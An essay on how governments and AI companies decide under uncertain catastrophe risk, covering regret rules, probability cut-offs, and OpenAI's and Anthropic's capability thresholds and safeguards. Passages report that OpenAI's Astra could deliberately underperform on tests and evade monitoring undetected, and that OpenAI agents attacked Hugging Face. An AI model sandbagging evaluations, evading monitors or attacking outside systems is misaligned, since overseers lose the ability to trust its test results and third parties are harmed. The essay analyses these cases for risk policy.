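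A stranger flaw in the regret rule is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option is not chosen. Given a choice between the 15-unit measure and doing nothing, the rule selects doing nothing. Suppose the government could also pay 40 units to remove 30% of the risk. This new measure would gain 20 units if the risk is 20%, so the regret from doing nothing rises from 5 to 20. The largest regret is 15 from the 15-unit measure and 39.64 from the new one. The rule now selects the 15-unit measure, although the risk and the costs and effects of the original options have not changed.

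Permissive rules don't have these problems, but they leave the government without an answer when it most needs one. They can also permit inconsistent decisions. The government could pay 5 units one month for a measure that removes a tenth of the risk, because the risk might be 20%. The next month, it could turn down an equally effective measure that costs 1 unit, because the risk might be 0.12%. No single probability supports both decisions, because the purchase makes sense only if the risk is above 5%, and the refusal only if it is below 1%.

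Levi broke ties by comparing the worst outcomes of the permitted options, which makes the choice depend on the end of the interval again. Rethink Priorities describes another remedy, proposed by the philosopher Sarah Moss. She holds that someone who acts has to adopt one probability from the interval, and that practical considerations may guide which one. Rethink Priorities suggests taking a higher figure when underestimating a risk would do much more damage than overestimating it, which favours adopting the middle measure.

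The government should also adopt the middle measure if it averages the two estimates, so most of the rules give the same result here. Their results would differ for a measure with a threshold of 15%, and a government choosing a rule in that case would be judging how likely the high estimate is to be correct.

### Policies that do well across the range

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid this choice by preferring policies that are worthwhile whatever the risk turns out to be. Their "no regret" policies include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents. They recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders to guard against bioweapons, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

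Such policies are attractive because their other benefits lower the threshold. If a measure costs C and brings other benefits worth S, the risk has to justify only the remaining cost, so the threshold is (C − S) / (rL). If the middle measure brought 0.9 units of other benefits, its threshold would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and both advisers should support it. If those benefits were worth 1 unit or more, the decision would not require an estimate of the risk.

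Narayanan and Kapoor's test is stricter, however, because a policy must be helpful even if the risk is negligible. A measure whose only benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe always fails, however cheap it is, so anyone who applies the test strictly is choosing as if the risk were zero. The test rules out the cheap measure, which is worth twelve times its cost even to the adviser who puts the risk at 0.12%.

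In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously promote open models and competition, although they accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They add that governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. That is reasonable advice for reversible policies, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

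*Radical Optionality* argues for keeping options open, which is a strategy for a wide range of scenarios. It proposes building the institutions that governments would need to govern very powerful AI, without committing them yet to a particular view of what it will do. This has the same benefit as a measure that the government can start now and cancel after a year. But the argument still depends on an estimate, since it assumes a "real possibility" that AI will transform society within ten years. Someone who thought this had a one-in-a-million chance would have little reason to pay for the institutions.

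### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

Some people would ignore very small probabilities, pointing out that maximizing expected value has absurd consequences when the stakes are enormous. In one version of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $1, and promises to give you $1 billion tomorrow. If you think there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that the stranger is honest, maximizing expected value means handing it over. If you round that chance down to zero, you can keep your wallet.

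Whether rounding tiny probabilities down to zero helps a skeptic about AI depends on what the skeptic believes. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether philosophers who dismiss the risk think it is negligible or think people may ignore a risk that is not negligible. Rounding down supports ignoring only the tiniest risks. The philosopher Bradley Monton, whom Rethink Priorities cites, sets his own cut-off at about one in 2 quadrillion, based on how much he would pay for a gamble with a tiny chance of a vast prize. The lower adviser's 0.12% is about one in 830. To round that to zero, the government would need a cut-off far higher than anyone needs to refuse Pascal's mugger, and it would then reject the cheap measure.

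Rounding down matters more to individual donors. Someone who ignores chances below one in 100 million would see no value in a donation that removes a billionth of the risk, whichever adviser is right. The philosopher Richard Chappell objects to this reasoning with a story about an asteroid about to destroy the Earth. In one version, people could build a billion missiles, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of knocking it off course. Together the missiles would have about a 63% chance of success, but if everyone rounds their own missile's chance down to zero, nobody builds one.

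Rethink Priorities defends a narrower version, in which people may round a probability down to zero only if their evidence is too coarse to tell the two apart. Someone who measures a board with a ruler marked in centimetres can't tell whether it is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide, and needn't act as though they could. This explains where the cut-off comes from, but not why people may round to zero rather than to some other number. If the evidence about AI is too coarse to tell 0.12% from zero, it is probably also too coarse to tell 0.12% from 1%, and the government could just as easily round up to 1%.

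Rethink Priorities concedes that when an asteroid missile's chance of success is uncertain, people should take the precaution of launching it, because wasting a missile is much better than losing the Earth. It finds rounding a tiny probability down to zero more acceptable when mistakes in either direction are equally serious, for example if terrorists might steal a missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Some donors to AI safety are in that position. If a gift has a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe and a similarly tiny chance of causing one by speeding up AI development, and no evidence shows which is larger, the donor can reasonably ignore both and choose on other grounds.

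## Acting because a danger cannot be ruled out

AI companies often have only weeks to decide whether a model is safe to release, and they rarely estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic instead test whether a new model has reached a capability threshold, an ability that each company has decided in advance would call for stricter safeguards. They apply the safeguards if they can't show that the model lacks the ability, even without proof that the model has it.

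According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company released the model with its third level of safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave would-be weapon makers enough help to require them.

### How OpenAI classed Astra as Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

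On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. The evidence was expert opinion and a few days of internal tests, which OpenAI called preliminary. It gave no probability. It began moving Astra into isolated test environments with restricted network access, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused any work that didn't meet the new requirements.

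By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence, described in *Path to Astra* (2026), and classed the model as Critical. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

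The expert-led tests are the most relevant, because the Critical level concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems. But the level also requires success against "many" of them, and OpenAI described expert-led tests on only one browser and one operating system, so it still had to judge how far the results would generalise. It released Astra on 3 September, since a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but doesn't forbid release.

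Later evidence mostly supports the rating. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the UK's AI Security Institute had Astra attack its hardest simulated company network. Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. However, the institute had given the models more access at the start than it intended.

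In November OpenAI also classed a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. Atom Heart Magazine's Italian article *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that this model couldn't beat fully hardened targets and solved none of the 15 hardest cases in one benchmark.

Critical is the highest level, so the threshold can't distinguish Astra from more dangerous successors. OpenAI now relies more on other checks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage of use and says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

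### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one.

In its summary of the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It places Opus 5.5 at CB-1 because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that Anthropic had "conservatively" treated as reaching that threshold. For one of those earlier models, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether *any* model had reached CB-1.

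For CB-2, Anthropic relied mostly on experts who tried to use the model for this kind of work. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that people outside the field didn't notice. Its test scores were also close to those of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already judged below the threshold.

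Anthropic still restricted the model's help with biology research that has both good and harmful uses. This was a middle course, since it gave more protection than CB-1 required even though the company had judged the model to be below CB-2. For two smaller models released soon afterwards, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reached the same judgements on both thresholds but left out the extra restrictions. It used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5 for weapons risks, reasoning that more capable models were also below CB-2.

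*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the earlier model, agrees that it probably hadn't reached CB-2 but finds the evidence limited. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources, which may have made the model look weaker than it was. Anthropic also disclosed no outside check of its weapons findings. These doubts also apply to Opus 5.5, because Anthropic judged it partly by comparison with Mythos 5.1.

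### The credence at which precaution pays

Suppose a company doesn't know whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. Safeguards cost 1 unit, which is wasted if the model is below the threshold. If the model is above it, the safeguards prevent 20 units of harm, a net saving of 19. The formula doctors use to decide whether to treat a possible disease, applied here, gives a minimum probability of 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. The company should apply the safeguards whenever it thinks the model is more than 5% likely to be above the threshold.

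Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would mean applying safeguards at any credence above zero, which resembles a worst-case rule. No company could work that way, because no set of tests brings the credence to exactly zero, so every model would need the strictest safeguards. In practice, someone decides that the remaining doubt is small enough to ignore, which sets a credence threshold even if nobody writes it down. A company that ignores doubts below 1% is acting as if necessary safeguards do 99 times as much good as unnecessary ones do harm. If it ignores doubts below 20%, the ratio is only 4 to 1.

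OpenAI's announcements and Anthropic's summary contain no such figure. Two companies could both say they can't rule out a danger when one puts its probability at 2% and the other at 40%.

The same test result may also rule out the danger for one model but not for another. Suppose a test catches nine in ten models above the threshold and wrongly flags one in ten below it. If the company's credence that a model is above the threshold is 20% before the test, a clean result lowers it to 2.7%, and the company can skip the safeguards. If its credence starts at 40%, a clean result lowers it only to 6.9%, and the company should apply them. As models improve, the starting credence rises, so a clean result is less reassuring.

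A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model can deliberately do badly on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitoring. Suppose a model above the threshold has a one in ten chance of fooling the test this way. The test then catches only 81% of models above the threshold, and a clean result lowers a 20% credence that a model is above it to just over 5%.

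### What false alarms cost

When a company decides which test score should trigger its safeguards, it has to weigh false alarms against delay. A very low threshold will trigger the safeguards when there is no danger, but a high one may trigger them too late.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for models above and below the threshold, but the models above it score higher on average. The best cut-off is the score x at which

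f₁(x) / f₀(x) = (1 − p) / p × 1/19

Here f₁(x) and f₀(x) measure how common the score is among models above and below the threshold, and p is the company's credence before the test. At this score, the credence after the test is exactly 5%. The table gives the errors at the best cut-off in four cases.

| Credence before the test | Gap between the average scores | Safe models that trigger safeguards | Dangerous models missed |
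|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 standard deviations | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 2 standard deviations | 41% | 4% |
| 50% | 2 standard deviations | 68% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1 standard deviation | 86% | 2% |

In the second case, about 63% of alarms are false. This is still the best policy, with an average loss of 0.67 units, compared with 1 unit for always applying the safeguards and 4 units for never applying them. A company whose alarms always prove justified is probably raising too few. OpenAI's August alarm about Astra was followed by a Critical rating, but one case isn't enough to tell whether the company's cut-off is right.

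In the last case, the test is weaker and the company should apply safeguards to almost every model, so testing saves only about 4% of the cost of applying them to all models.

Starting with a credence that is too low usually does more harm than starting with one that is too high. In the second example, a company that underestimates the initial odds by a factor of 20 sets its cut-off too high, and its average cost rises from 0.67 to 1.71 units. Overestimating the odds by the same factor raises the average cost to 0.92 units.

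Safeguards can use a lot of computing power and delay work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Much of its work on Astra was still on hold in mid-August. It had also stopped some training for two weeks, in response to both the Astra finding and a July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

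Suppose safeguards would prevent 20 units of harm if a model is dangerous. Raising their cost from 1 unit to 4 raises the probability of danger needed to justify them from 5% to 20%. A company can therefore justify cheaper safeguards on weaker evidence.

### From a capability to a probability of harm

Capability thresholds are popular because a company can measure a model's abilities before release, but not how many criminals will try to misuse the model or how well their targets will defend themselves.

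*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. A company could compare a model's estimated risk with the risk threshold, or use the threshold to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. For now, the paper recommends using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions because risk estimates are unreliable.

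Setting them this way requires several estimates. Suppose 40 criminal groups would use a model that has reached the threshold, and that it raises each group's chance of a successful attack by 10 percentage points. That makes 4 extra successful attacks. If each does 10 units of damage and safeguards stop half of them, the safeguards prevent 20 units of harm, the figure behind the 5% threshold. If only 4 groups would use the same model, the safeguards would prevent 2 units, and the company should act only if its credence is above 50%. With 400 groups, the safeguards would prevent 200 units, and the company should act if its credence is above 0.5%.

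The disagreement over catastrophe estimates therefore still matters. If the 20 units came from the adviser who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and the expected harm is proportional to that risk, the adviser who puts it at 0.12% would expect the safeguards to prevent only 0.12 units of harm. For that adviser, safeguards that cost 1 unit would not be worthwhile even if the model had certainly reached the threshold.

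In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds that companies have published and found many only weakly connected to evidence about harm. Most of the thresholds describe an AI ability. Meta instead starts from outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. The startup Magic gives figures, including a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws.

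Jackson and colleagues propose linking abilities to harm with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities and the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that point to it. In the example above, the quantities would include whether the model has the ability, how many groups get access to it, how often their attacks succeed and how much damage they do. An analyst can enter a new test result and recalculate everything that depends on it. If a clean result lowers the credence that the model has the ability from 20% to 2.7%, the expected harm that safeguards prevent falls from 4 units to 0.54, which is less than the safeguards cost.

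The network can also use evidence from outside the laboratory. In early 2025, for example, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. That case is better evidence about the link between ability and harm than a benchmark score. Jackson and colleagues apply their method to phishing, which is common enough to provide data, and they don't propose a final threshold. For catastrophes that have never happened, most of the numbers would still be guesses, but critics could see and dispute each one.

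### Moving thresholds and unreliable tests

A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them, as Anthropic did when it reworded its CB-2 threshold in the spring of 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, the old wording covered models that could help teams with moderate resources and expert support. To meet the new one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

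Anthropic called this a clarification in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that it makes the threshold strictly harder to reach and so weakens the policy. In its June system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2, although it thought the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgment would be hard to defend under the old wording.

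A company can have a good reason to change a threshold, since research may show that an ability matters less than people thought. But a change made while models are approaching the threshold is suspicious, and the company could address that suspicion by reporting its judgement under both the old and new wordings.

Anthropic's February policy also puts less emphasis in general on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary. The change may suit the evidence better, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to a commitment.

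The other objection is that tests are least reliable near the threshold, where companies need them most. Anthropic can be fairly confident that Opus 5.5 couldn't replace its research staff, because the model scored 55.8% on an internal engineering test and the company thinks a model that could replace them would score 85%. It has no comparable margin for CB-2, and it called the June decision on Mythos 5 a much less clear judgement than those on earlier models.

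Measurement mistakes near the threshold may not matter much if harm rises gradually with ability, because a model just above the threshold is only slightly more dangerous than one just below it. But the threshold has to be in the right place, because if a model can do serious harm well below CB-2, a company could measure its abilities perfectly and still apply too few safeguards.
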